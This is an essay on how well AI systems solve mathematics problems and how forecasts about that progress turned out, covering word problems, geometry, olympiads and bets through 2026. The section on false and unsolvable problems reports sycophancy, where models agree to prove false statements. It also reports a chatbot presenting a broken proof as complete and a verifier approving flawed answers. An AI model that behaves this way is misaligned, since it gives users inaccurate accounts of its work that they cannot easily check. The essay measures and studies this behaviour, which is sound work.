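The computer scientist Ernest Davis made the best-known version of the argument about everyday knowledge in *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that, as of May 2023, no AI could reliably solve elementary mathematical word problems. That December, he repeated this judgement for problems like the coin exercise.

Davis pointed out that a word problem requires knowledge of mathematics, language, and how the world works. People rarely notice the last of these because everyone past early childhood has it. In one of his examples, someone pours 200 cubic centimetres of water into a cylindrical container 8 cm across and 20 cm high, then places a solid rock cube, 4 cm on a side, flat on the bottom. How high is the water?

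The base of the cylinder has an area of 16π, or about 50.3 square centimetres. If the water covers the cube, water and cube together fill 200 + 64 = 264 cubic centimetres, so the water stands at 264 / 50.3, or about 5.25 cm. That is above the top of the cube, so the assumption was right. With only 100 cubic centimetres of water, the cube would stick out, and the water would fill only the space around it, to a height of about 2.9 cm. To choose between the two calculations, a solver has to know that rock keeps its shape, that water flows around it and that two things cannot occupy the same place, none of which is stated in the problem.

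The failures Davis collected do not match how difficult the problems are for people. In one experiment, researchers connected GPT-4 to WolframAlpha, a program that does exact calculations. Together they correctly found the probability that a random 100-by-100 grid of zeros and ones is invertible in arithmetic modulo 2, which most graduates could not do. But when asked whether two people could each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other, the combined system wrongly answered no. The lake is about 300 miles long, so two people could live that far apart along its shore.

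Some of these failures had more to do with how models produced answers than with a lack of knowledge. Davis asked Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, how many marbles four children had in total. It answered 11 before doing the sum, then correctly listed the children's marbles as 5, 2, 3 and 2, which add up to 12. Later models write out their working first, so they should avoid this mistake.

Other failures came from shortcuts in the training data. One system that Davis describes seemed to have learned to multiply when a problem contained the word "every" and to divide when it contained "each". This worked on most of the problems in its collection, but it would have failed on "Sam mowed 4 lawns. If he charged 2 bucks for each lawn, how much did he earn?"

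Davis's claim was about the technology of 2023, and he did not argue that text could never supply the missing knowledge. Results since then suggest that it mostly can, at least for problems at this level. Open models have scored above 90% on GSM8K, whose problems require an understanding of giving, buying and sharing.

AI models still made mistakes in 2025. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, which the model's developer, xAI, paid for but did not edit, includes a problem about delivering 80 flagstones of 75 pounds each in trucks that can carry 2,000 pounds each. The delivery needs four trucks because each can hold only 26 whole flagstones, but dividing the total weight by 2,000 gives three. In ten attempts each, o4-mini-high never solved the problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it three times and Grok 4 solved it every time. The evaluator says he got it wrong at first too, so the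 error hardly shows that machines lack a kind of understanding that people have. In another problem, which Grok 4 solved in only six of ten attempts, it correctly stated what a dozen is and then got it wrong on the next line.

The weakness is easier to see in problems that combine arithmetic with a separate piece of everyday reasoning, such as those in AgentCoMa, one of the sets that Zhao and colleagues used. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 96.6% on GSM8K but only 75.0% on AgentCoMa, and no other model in the study did better on AgentCoMa. Its score dropped to 60.5% on the reversed versions, while Nemotron-32B's fell further, from 71.3% to 43.8%. Combining two skills is evidently harder for these models than using either alone, as Davis warned in 2023. But these models are small by commercial standards, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of the best systems of 2026.

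Even if the weakness persists, its effect on the forecast depends on which problems are counted. Davis notes that real-world problems are common in primary school and extremely rare in advanced mathematics courses. He doubted that these limitations would matter much for proving theorems from precise statements. Chess programs play superbly but can't name a fork or discuss a chess article, and a machine might similarly prove theorems without understanding water or marbles. He expected common sense to matter in applied mathematics and, with less confidence, in reading proofs that people write for one another. The objection therefore applies most to homework, where models have also improved most.

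### False and unsolvable problems

A student who cannot prove a statement may begin to suspect that it is false, but language models have been slow to develop this habit. In May 2023, Davis asked Bing Chat to prove Fermat's little theorem by induction. According to the theorem, if a prime number p does not divide a, then a raised to the power p − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. The chatbot's proof relied on p dividing p − 1, which is impossible. The chatbot presented the proof as complete even though it had arrived at a remainder of 2 instead of 1.

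The theorem is at least true. If a model goes along with a false statement, its proof must contain an error. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy. *BrokenMath* (2025) tests for it with theorems from advanced competitions. A language model changes each theorem into something false but plausible, and an expert checks the result. For example, replacing "perfect square" with "fourth power" in the 1988 olympiad problem would make it false, because a = 2 and b = 8 give a quotient of 4, which is not a fourth power. A careful solver would find this counterexample in a minute or two by trying small numbers.

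Another model then sorts the responses into four categories. The worst responses try to prove the false statement, and the best disprove it and reconstruct the original theorem. Models are more likely to accept a false statement when the original problem is difficult for them. Unfortunately, those are the problems on which a user is least able to spot the error.

*Euston* (2026) traces the behaviour to training. In reinforcement learning on problems that always have an answer, a model earns a reward for answers and nothing for silence, so it learns to produce answers. If someone weakens a lemma's assumption or reverses an inequality, the model will still write a fluent derivation.

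The fault is hard to measure. MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, asks them to prove false statements and grades each response from 0 to 2. Under the rubric given in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a model gets 0 points if it treats the statement as true, 1 if it says it cannot prove the statement but does not call it false, and 2 if it says that the statement is false or needs changing. Full marks don't require a counterexample, so a model that called every statement false would get a perfect score on a test made up of false statements, even though it would be useless to a mathematician.

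*Euston* addresses this by pairing each true statement from a research paper with a corrupted version of it. The statements come from BrokenArXiv, a family of tests built from real preprints. When half the statements are true, always answering "false" scores 50%, the same as guessing. The method also trains the model on such pairs, so it has to learn to tell true statements from corrupted ones instead of learning to refuse.

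Models can do some of this checking when someone asks for it. Zhao and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to inspect their reversed problems and reject any with more than one possible answer, which catches many of the problems that supply too little data. As a further check, they required the model's answer to match the hidden number. But a request to prove a statement, unlike a question about whether a problem has a single answer, encourages the model to assume that a proof exists.

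False premises matter far more in research, where nobody knows in advance whether a statement is true, than in exercises and olympiads, where examiners try hard not to set false problems. For example, anyone who had asked a model to prove the pattern in the Kazhdan–Lusztig coefficients of matroids would have been asking it to prove something false. Most of the answers to Erdős problems that Aletheia's Verifier approved were flawed. Those errors include faulty proofs of true statements, so they don't measure sycophancy, but the consequence is much the same for a mathematician who has to read the answers.

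### Space and diagrams

People solve many geometry problems by looking at them, whereas models, at least in 2025, solved them by calculating. In all the geometry that Epoch AI examined, Grok 4 tended to place the figure on a grid and work with coordinates, and other leading models did the same.

One AIME problem from 2025 takes the parabola y = x² − 4, rotates it by 60° anticlockwise around the origin, and asks where the two curves meet in the lower right quarter of the plane. The models applied the formula for a rotation, substituted one curve into the other and arrived at

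3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0,

which they then solved. A person who pictures the curves can notice that the rotation has the same effect here as a reflection in the line y = −√3x. The meeting point has to lie on that line, so it is enough to solve x² + √3x − 4 = 0. Both methods give the point (1.31, −2.27), roughly, but the second takes a few lines.

A long method is often good enough for a machine. Every leading model solved this problem reliably. Grok 4 was also the first model on MathArena to solve a problem about random lines through a hexagon. The official solution is a neat argument that starts with triangles, but Grok 4 described each line by four coordinates and computed a quadruple integral. A contestant would run out of time on that calculation, but a computer can finish it and get the same correct answer.

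The method fails when the picture is hard to turn into coordinates. One problem that no model had solved at the time involves cutting a cardboard triangle into six pieces, turning three of them over and rearranging all six into a triangle with a hole. The official solution needs only standard facts about angles and lengths. To use coordinates, a solver would have to work out where every corner ends up after the pieces move, which takes a very long calculation. Epoch AI expected larger models to manage it eventually.

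Another test, inspired by a children's toy, involves two identical four-sided solids, each with two equilateral faces and two faces that are right-angled triangles with equal legs. Gluing them together along a right-angled face makes an ordinary square pyramid. It has five faces rather than six because two of the remaining triangles lie in the same plane and form a square. Anyone holding the pieces sees this at once. Grok 4 got it right in six of ten attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro in three, and o3 and o4-mini-high in none. In its correct attempts, Grok 4 worked out the coordinates.

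In 2026, Golikov and colleagues tested a simpler spatial skill, reading text laid out on a grid. In one version the text runs left to right along the first row, right to left along the second, and so on. In another it runs down the first column and up the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on AIME 2024 problems written in rows but 65% on the same problems written in columns. Qwen3-30B dropped from 16% to about 1%. A model receives the grid one row at a time, so in the column version the neighbouring letters of a word are a row apart in its input.

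This tests layout rather than geometry, and few people write problems in columns of single letters. A model allowed to run code could also undo the pattern with a short program. But the mathematics was identical in both versions, so about a third of Gemini's answers went wrong only because of where the letters were. A diagram made of typed characters would presumably cause similar trouble for a strictly text-only system. The text-based drawing language in MATH avoids this by stating the coordinates, which suits the way models already work.

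### Reeves's challenge

Each of these tests looks for one weakness, but in December 2025 Daniel Reeves asked for any problem that he could solve and the leading models could not. Reeves has a doctorate in algorithmic game theory and does mathematics for fun, but does not consider himself a mathematician. In *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall*, he gave a 67% chance that nobody would find such a problem.

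The rules are in Manifold's *Does AI Pareto-dominate technical but non-mathematician humans at math?* Commenters had until 10 January 2026. The models were GPT-5.2-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and only one of them had to succeed. They could write and run code, so the test was not strictly limited to text, but Reeves told them not to search the web. Trick questions and failures to read a messy diagram did not count. A model failed if it gave the wrong answer more than half the time in fresh sessions. Reeves could take about two full days and accept hints.

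Reeves already knew of one puzzle that fooled all three models. Swarna is swimming in a circular lake, and Chuck, who cannot swim, runs along the shore at speed c. How fast must she swim to reach land without meeting him? Her best strategy is to swim in a small circle around the centre until Chuck is exactly opposite her, and then leave the circle along a tangent. This works at a speed of about 0.22c. The models had her head straight for the shore instead, which requires a speed above c / (π + 1), or about 0.24c. The tangent route is slightly longer, but Chuck has much farther to run. The models found it once Reeves told them that a better answer existed. He says that he would have made the same mistake and needed only the same hint, so the puzzle did not count as a human victory.

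The models had mixed results on shape puzzles. GPT-5.2, without web search, gave the wrong answer when asked how many connected pieces a single flat cut can make of a bagel, but Gemini correctly answered two. For a fork made of cake, Gemini used the bend in the handle to find a cut that gives six pieces. Other participants then found ways to get seven or nine if the fork curves enough. Reeves thought Gemini was better than him at picturing these shapes. Gemini's answers suggest that models trained on text have some grasp of shape.

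In the main candidate, a step consists of splitting a whole number's digits into groups and adding the groups, so that 124 can become 12 + 4 = 16. The problem is to prove that three such steps are always enough to reach a single digit. The obvious approach, adding all the digits separately every time, can take more than three steps. A number made of 199 ones becomes 199, then 19, then 10, then 1, which takes four steps. But if one pair of ones stays together as an 11 in the first step, the sum is 208, which becomes 10 and then 1.

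The general proof uses the same idea. Keeping two neighbouring digits together raises the sum by nine times the first digit, so by at most 81. The solver can form one pair after another, raising the sum by small amounts until it is just past a round number such as 1,000 or 20,000. Nearly all the digits of that sum are then zero, and two more steps are enough.

The person who posed the problem found that neither GPT-5.2 nor Gemini 3 Pro could solve it. Reeves reached a proof through a long discussion with GPT-5.2, and he felt that the good ideas had come from the model. When GPT-5.2 attempted a complete proof itself, it found the useful trick of pairing digits, but the proof failed because it filled a gap with the false claim that many numbers can be reduced to two digits in one step. The poser refuted this claim with a number made of 102 ones, for which the smallest possible sum is 102.

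Reeves was unsure how to interpret this. He thought it 50% likely that he had contributed meaningfully and 50% likely that he could have found the proof alone in two days, and he considered settling the market at 25%. Another participant objected that if a human victory required both, the human's chance was 25% and the AI's was 75%. Reeves kept trading open while he decided, and after his update of 23 January 2026 the market stood at 28%. That price probably reflects how traders expected him to settle the market more than their opinion of the models.

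Whatever the verdict, the challenge shows how scarce problems that an educated amateur could solve and the models could not had become. People searched for weeks, and the best they came up with was a proof the amateur could not confidently claim as his own.

### Error rates in 2026

By May 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* was advising test designers to give up at least one of four things: a text-only format, short tasks, easy grading, and questions on which human experts do better than models. Sceptics can therefore no longer assume that an expert will beat the best models on a short, text-only problem whose answer a program can check.

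Memorisation still inflates the scores of small open models, but it cannot be the main reason the strongest models succeed. GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8% when the text was scrambled, and the better open models lost at most four points on reversed school problems. The premise about common sense still holds mainly for open models on mixed problems, where the best one tested gave wrong answers a quarter of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a 35% error rate on text in columns, which is high for a leading model, but using coordinates or a short program avoids much of the difficulty with spatial layout.

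False statements remain the most serious problem. The error rate depends heavily on how hard the question is, from schoolbook identities to research lemmas. At the research end, more than two thirds of Aletheia's gradable answers to Erdős problems were fundamentally flawed in December 2025. The commercial models in these tests date from early 2026 or before, so later ones may well do better. But users who can't check a proof still have no good way of knowing whether a fluent one is right.

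## Dated forecasts and how they turned out

People on both sides have made predictions with dates and numbers, and some have bet money on them. Forecasts from 2021 and 2022 about exercises and olympiads mostly underestimated the pace of progress, while those from 2025 about harder problems overestimated it in some cases and underestimated it in others. Most forecasts about research mathematics run until 2030, but one of the best-known sceptics already expects to lose his bet.

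### The MATH forecasts of 2021

When the MATH collection appeared in 2021, the best model solved 6.9% of its problems. *Language models surprised us* recounts that MATH's creators wrote that, if trends continued, substantial progress would require better algorithms and not just larger models.

That summer Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley whose group had created MATH, commissioned forecasts of the best MATH score as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The forecasters, on a platform called Hypermind, were generalists with good records on other questions. They predicted 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure was wild, and wasn't sure his own range for that year would have reached 50%.

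Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, three years ahead of the forecast. The forecasters had given almost no probability to such a high score that year. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects. They predicted 57%, and the best model got 68%.

Comments on Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) suggest two reasons why the forecasts missed by so much. The first is that researchers had tried only GPT-2 and GPT-3 on MATH at the time, without chain of thought or voting. The 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest Minerva had 360 times as many. The second is that Hypermind's software limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities. One forecaster who complained about this limit still thought that, without it, there was a 90% chance that the actual score of 50.3% would have been above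 their 95th percentile.

The next round of forecasts was much more accurate. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares forecasts that several groups and Steinhardt himself made in the summer of 2022 with the results a year later. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4. Steinhardt had given a 41% chance to a score below that, so he had slightly overestimated progress. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, was slightly more accurate than he was across MATH and MMLU combined. Hypermind's forecasters had the MATH result within their range but were again far off on MMLU.

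In the opening round of a tournament that Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, the generalist forecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, and the best score passed that a year early. Minerva came out at about the time these forecasts were due, and Steinhardt suspects that the AI experts did better partly because they had heard of it. In the final round, the experts' median for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's.

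Steinhardt also checked whether his forecast had been right for the reasons he gave. He had expected gains from better voting, better prompts, more mathematical training text and possibly larger models. He roughly attributed 8 percentage points of the actual gain to training on step-by-step solutions written by a model, 5 to a larger model, 4 to a better balance between model size and data, and 2 to more data overall. He subtracted 1 point because GPT-4 had less extra training on mathematics than Minerva. He had forgotten that larger models usually get more data, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects.

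All these scores are for models working without calculators or code. Soon afterwards, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH with a tool for running code, but this did not count under the rules. One participant in the discussion defended the rule, arguing that many AIME problems become far easier if a script can try all 1,000 possible answers.

### An olympiad gold by 2025

In November 2021, AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a prediction on which their views of AI progress differed. They settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025, and bet for credit as forecasters. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave this an 8% chance and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16%.

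Christiano, who had competed at the olympiad in 2008, thought the most likely winner was a specialised theorem prover in a lucky year. Long mechanical calculation can solve many geometry problems, inequalities in three variables and certain kinds of equation, and a contestant sometimes needs only four of the six problems for gold. He thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve the hard combinatorics problems, because each tends to need its own idea. Yudkowsky gave no detailed argument and said he would have to look into it before being more precise.

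Some readers thought both estimates were too low. One said 30%, purely on intuition. Another, who had served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a harder contest, pointed to the 2015 olympiad. Its five easiest problems included two in geometry, a Diophantine equation and a functional equation. He thought a program built for such problems might have scored 35 of the 42 points while being nowhere near solving the hardest problem.

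By the summer of 2025, the exact terms of the bet mattered. Yudkowsky had written about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano's version required an AI built before the contest. Under his own wording, Yudkowsky could have won if a company had solved the July problems in December.

Christiano set out his conditions on the Manifold market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to exist before 15 July 2025 and finish each day's problems within four and a half hours. It could draft any number of proofs but had to submit just one per problem, and only complete solutions counted. Nobody could adjust the AI after seeing the problems. He said he would have given the looser version about a 10% chance.

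The market stood at 45% on 12 July. A week later OpenAI announced a gold-medal result, and the price jumped to 93%. Christiano then confirmed that the market should resolve as "yes", so nobody had to decide between the two deadlines.

Christiano blamed part of his error on people's tendency to overestimate how hard tasks in their own field are. His first reaction had been that 2025 was completely out of reach, and he raised his estimate within days, after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky had also picked this question because it was where they disagreed most, which made it more likely that Christiano had misjudged it. But Christiano said these biases were not the main explanation, because public progress in mathematics had been close to the 90th percentile of what he expected.

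Yudkowsky had given a gold medal a 16% probability and Christiano had given it 8%, so the outcome of their bet favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 2. That is one bit of evidence, or a doubling of the odds. An observer who had thought the two equally likely to understand the subject better would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67% to 33%. Without a gold medal, the ratio would have been 92% to 84% in Christiano's favour, which is only about an eighth of a bit.

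One bit is weak evidence, since Yudkowsky would need to win seven independent bets like this one to be favoured by more than 100 to one (2⁷ = 128). Even doubling the odds in his favour is probably too much, because, as Christiano noted, neither of them had thought about the question carefully. Both considered a gold medal unlikely. The reader who said 30% on intuition beat Yudkowsky by 0.9 bits and Christiano by 1.9, but few people would conclude that this reader understood the subject best.

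### The bet against short timelines

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who thought AGI might be only a few years away. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists the seven events they chose. Two were mathematical: a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator, and an olympiad gold medal. Another three were a score on MMLU, a score on a programming test, and a very expensive training run. The last two were physical: a robot that could wash dishes, unload a dishwasher and put everything away, and a self-driving Tesla that made less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

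Barnett and Besiroglu would win if at most one of these had happened by the deadline. They bet $500 at even odds with a deadline at the start of 2026, and another $500 to win $1,500 with a deadline at the start of 2030.

What they thought the chances were can't be inferred from these odds. The 2026 bet, at even odds, was worth taking if the chance of winning was above 50%, and the 2030 bet if it was above 25%. Barnett said openly that he would probably lose the 2030 bet. After Minerva's result, he put his chances of winning at 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, so he would expect only to break even on each bet.

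Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December. Barnett did not think he had technically lost yet, but he considered losing so likely that he preferred to pay at once.

He explained that MATH was easier than he had thought. He had relied on other people's descriptions of it as a difficult, competition-level test. When he read the problems, after Minerva, he found that many required only putting numbers into a formula, and he later estimated that about 80% did. He also realised how small the model behind the 6.9% had been. He therefore said in 2022 that he had learned more about the dataset than about the abilities of language models.

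One critic replied that this was no reason to keep expecting slow progress, because if models could already do so much in 2022, AI had been further along than Barnett believed when he offered the bet. The critic seems to have been right. An easy dataset can explain the surprise over MATH, but not the olympiad gold three years later.

By the time he conceded, Barnett accepted that his timelines had been too long. He added that he had not thought carefully about the seven events, and that he could have seen he was likely to lose just by extending past trends. He still defended his prediction about the dishwashing robot, one of the two events that a text-only system could not bring about by itself.

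Some people who disagreed with Barnett and Besiroglu made the opposite mistake and expected progress too soon. One commenter expected all seven events by 2024, but the olympiad gold did not come until July 2025.

### Forecasts that proved too fast

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred extremely hard problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted the best score that AI would reach on it by the end of 2025. The respondents generally expected fast progress, and half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

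The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The close match was partly luck. The best score was 2% when the survey opened and jumped to about 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model. Forecasts made before the announcement had a median about 30% below the eventual result, and those made after it had a median about 10% above, so the two errors seem to have cancelled out.

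The review's writer had been too optimistic. In May 2025 he expected the score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems were undergraduate level, half were graduate level and a quarter were research level, so a model that could solve every problem below research level would score about 75%.

He later gave two reasons for his mistake. First, the problems' difficulty levels did not match what models find hard, especially because a model can sometimes guess an answer by an informal argument without doing the mathematics the problem was meant to test. Second, he had read too much into the jump in o3's score. OpenAI had also measured that score itself, whereas Epoch's own tests of o3 gave at most 18.7%, so forecasters who extended the trend started from too high a point.

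Respondents also overestimated progress in programming. Their median forecast for the SWE-bench Verified test was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the results of the five technical tests slightly less accurately than those who expected them later, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Research mathematics by 2030

Reeves's Manifold question, *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?*, stood at 19% in late October 2025. Its traders disagreed mainly about whether recent progress would continue. One noted that in two years models had gone from guessing on an easier American contest to an average score on the national olympiad. He thought models were especially likely to keep improving at mathematics because a machine can check its own work. Another replied that people went from the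 first flight to the Moon in under seventy years but have not been back recently.

The question is void if AGI comes first, so the 19% is the chance that a machine will be superhuman at mathematics by 2030 only in cases where it doesn't. Suppose the chance of AGI before 2030 is 25%, and that an AGI would also be superhuman at mathematics. With a 19% chance in the remaining cases, the overall chance would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.19, or about 39%. A trader who thinks superhuman mathematics requires AGI should bet on "no", no matter how fast they expect progress to be.

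In March 2025 Daniel Litt, the mathematician quoted earlier on the olympiad, bet Besiroglu that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that matched the best few of 2025, at a similar cost to human experts. Litt gave odds of 3 to 1, which made sense for him only if he put the AI's chances below 25%. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes his February 2026 statement that he now expected to lose. His estimate of the AI's chances had therefore at least doubled in eleven months.

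*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the terms for a public market on the bet. By March 2030, the best models must be able to write number theory papers good enough for *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 of computation each. They must be able to do this repeatedly, so one paper is not normally enough. Litt is the judge and has said he will lean towards Besiroglu in unclear cases. The market stood at 63% in April 2026.

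One trader who bet on "no" thought that an AI able to write *Annals* papers for $100,000 each would completely transform research. *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, so the AI could match its yearly output for $4 million. For $400 million it could produce a hundred times as much, which he guessed would be worth more than all the mathematics that people do in a year. Others pointed out that an AI might get into *Annals* by a narrower route, such as disproving a conjecture or finding a construction that people had thought impossible.

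Something like this happened in May 2026, when OpenAI published an AI's disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points. *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers said he would recommend the disproof to *Annals* without hesitation. In *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), an interview published that September, Litt accepts that the AI solved the problem autonomously and finds the result impressive. But he argues that models still struggle with intuition, building theories and finding the right questions. A single paper also doesn't meet the requirement of repeated success in number theory.

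The terms allow one exception. A single extraordinary result would be enough, and Litt's own example was an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

In July 2025, after the olympiad gold, Willison (2025) quoted Litt as saying that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. He argued that good research takes months or years rather than an hour and a half, and that models lacked long-term planning, clear rewards and enough training data. He added that some or all of these obstacles might soon disappear. Seven months later, he expected to lose his bet with Besiroglu.

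### A prediction for the end of 2026

In early 2026, *Forward looking* (An, 2026) predicted that by the end of the year AI systems would be better than the median professional mathematician at both proving research-level statements and checking proofs. The prediction was about proofs in ordinary language, not Lean. An gave no probability but said what would prove him wrong, including impressive demonstrations that nobody could repeat, large numbers of low-quality proofs, and checkers that failed on long arguments.

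The part about proving looks plausible. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models solved over half of the ten research questions in the First Proof challenge of February 2026 in a week. A typical mathematician would probably struggle to do that with questions outside their own speciality. But the entrants' models had varying amounts of human help, and An was comparing AI with a randomly chosen mathematician working for a similar time.

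The part of An's forecast about checking proofs is harder to judge. Aletheia's Verifier had recently approved many flawed answers to Erdős problems, so An was predicting a large improvement. Testing his claim would require mathematicians and models to check the same proofs, including some with known errors.

Some forecasts are too vague to test this way. *A prediction on AI and mathematics* predicts superhuman AI mathematicians within ten years, because a machine can give itself almost unlimited practice in pure mathematics. Its author would be "quite surprised" if this didn't happen, but gives no probability and deliberately leaves "superhuman" undefined.

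### What the errors had in common

The most common mistake was misjudging how hard a problem would be for a machine. Barnett relied on the label "competition-level", and Christiano, despite his experience as a contestant, at first dismissed gold by 2025. Epoch's writer erred in the other direction when he sorted problems by academic level.

Human scores on MATH probably added to the confusion. The dataset's creators gave 20 of its problems to six university students. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time olympiad gold medallist solved 18. The medallist's only errors were slips in arithmetic, so the lost marks can make the test sound harder than it is.

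Low early scores also misled people because few large models had been tried. The 6.9% on MATH was low mostly because the model was small and didn't use chain of thought. The 2% on FrontierMath stood for about a month before o3 scored around 25%. Scores from the first weeks of a new test are therefore a poor basis for forecasts.

Extrapolating from slow trends explains only some of the errors in these forecasts. It fits the MATH paper's remark about scale, which was based on results from early models. But Barnett went wrong because he did not extrapolate, and Christiano had almost no trend to work from. In Epoch's survey, the worst technical forecast was for a cybersecurity test. The median was 20 points too low, apparently in part because respondents had ignored existing trends.

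Many forecasters were also too sure of their numbers. The 2021 forecasters could have kept their median of 12.7% and still done respectably if they had given a large jump a reasonable chance. Steinhardt credits practice for his own wider ranges. By 2025 overconfidence had decreased, at least among people who volunteered for surveys. For FrontierMath, 76.5% of respondents' ranges contained the result, against a target of 80%.

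These failures all stem from Minerva's result, which proved the 2021 forecasts wrong, made the tournament's opening round obsolete and left Barnett much less confident in his bet. Counting them as three separate failures would exaggerate how often forecasters underestimate AI, especially since the 2023 MATH forecasts and the FrontierMath median were close to the actual results.

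## Results on competition and textbook problems

On a narrow reading, the forecast covers only problems that somebody has already solved, namely exercises, exam questions and contest problems. It had come true for contests by the summer of 2026. The leading models made almost no mistakes on contest papers with numerical answers, and several systems reportedly got full marks on the July 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The evidence on textbook problems is less direct, but it also supports the forecast.

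### Contests that ask for a number

The AIME and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) are contests for strong high school students. MathArena tests models on each year's new problems, which leaves little time for the problems to enter the models' training data.

In 2025 these contests could still separate the best models. Epoch AI's *Math competitions* reports that GPT-5 scored 78% on the 15 problems in the harder half of an HMMT paper. It solved 14 of them at least once, and other models solved the remaining one. So GPT-5 lost most of its marks on problems it solved on some attempts but not on others.

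By May 2026, GPT-5.5 was scoring 97% on both AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes such contests as saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish the best models. In June, Doroshenko (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 100% on AIME 2026 and GPT-5.4 at 99.17%, or one wrong answer in 120, in *AI Benchmark Digest*. GPT-5.4 is older than GPT-5.5 but scored higher, so the order at the top is probably mostly luck.

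MathArena also collected twelve problems from 2025 contests that every model it tried that August had failed. By May 2026, the best score on this set, called Apex, was 80%. Models had probably failed a few of the problems by bad luck, so some improvement was to be expected, but luck can't account for a rise that large.

A text-only claim does not cover problems with pictures, which are still harder for models than for people, relative to other problems. Kangaroo 2025, a multiple-choice contest that MathArena gives to models as images, is much easier for people than the AIME, but GPT-5.5 scored 94.9% on it, slightly below its AIME score. Doroshenko lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 100% on the paper for the oldest pupils and 96.67% on one for younger pupils.

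### The International Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 to 2026

Contestants at the olympiad must write proofs for six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four problems and scored 28 points, which was enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. The systems worked in formal languages, and Willison notes that people first had to translate the problems by hand. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) identifies the language as Lean and reports that the systems needed only minutes for one problem but up to three days for others. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the proofs under the olympiad's rules. The organisers did not certify the score. They first certified AI systems' scores in 2025.

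Lean automatically rejects any faulty step, so a system can try many proofs and keep one that passes. But translators had already put the problems into Lean for the system, and the three days it took is far longer than a contestant gets. The 2024 result is therefore weak evidence that a machine can solve problems from the text people write. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, the subject in which Christiano had expected language models to struggle most.

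In 2025 the systems read the official problems and wrote their solutions in ordinary prose. An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six within the time limit, for 35 points. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs by the same criteria as students' work. The Independent quotes the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score. Deep Think had no tools or internet access, though Willison reports that Google had given it a selection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints.

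OpenAI also announced a score of 35 points, for an experimental model that it described as general-purpose. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) explains that the company had not entered the competition and ran the test itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that three former olympiad medallists graded the proofs, and that the model had the same two sessions as the students, with no internet, tools or code. OpenAI published the proofs, so outsiders could check them, but the organisers never confirmed its score.

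Both systems scored exactly at the gold threshold, as Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports, so one lost point would have meant silver. Of the 630 students, 67 won gold and five had perfect scores.

Both systems missed the same problem, Problem 6, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. This is another combinatorics problem, in which the task is to cover a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square bare in each row and each column. Leaving the diagonal bare takes 4,048 tiles, and it is hard to see how to do better, but a cleverer arrangement needs only 2,112. A contestant has to find that arrangement and prove that no other uses fewer tiles.

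The public could not use either of these models at the time. MathArena found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model released before the contest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* reports that it solved one fairly hard problem and came close on two easier ones, counting the best of four attempts. The article takes this as a sign that Deep Think had mostly realised potential that earlier models already had.

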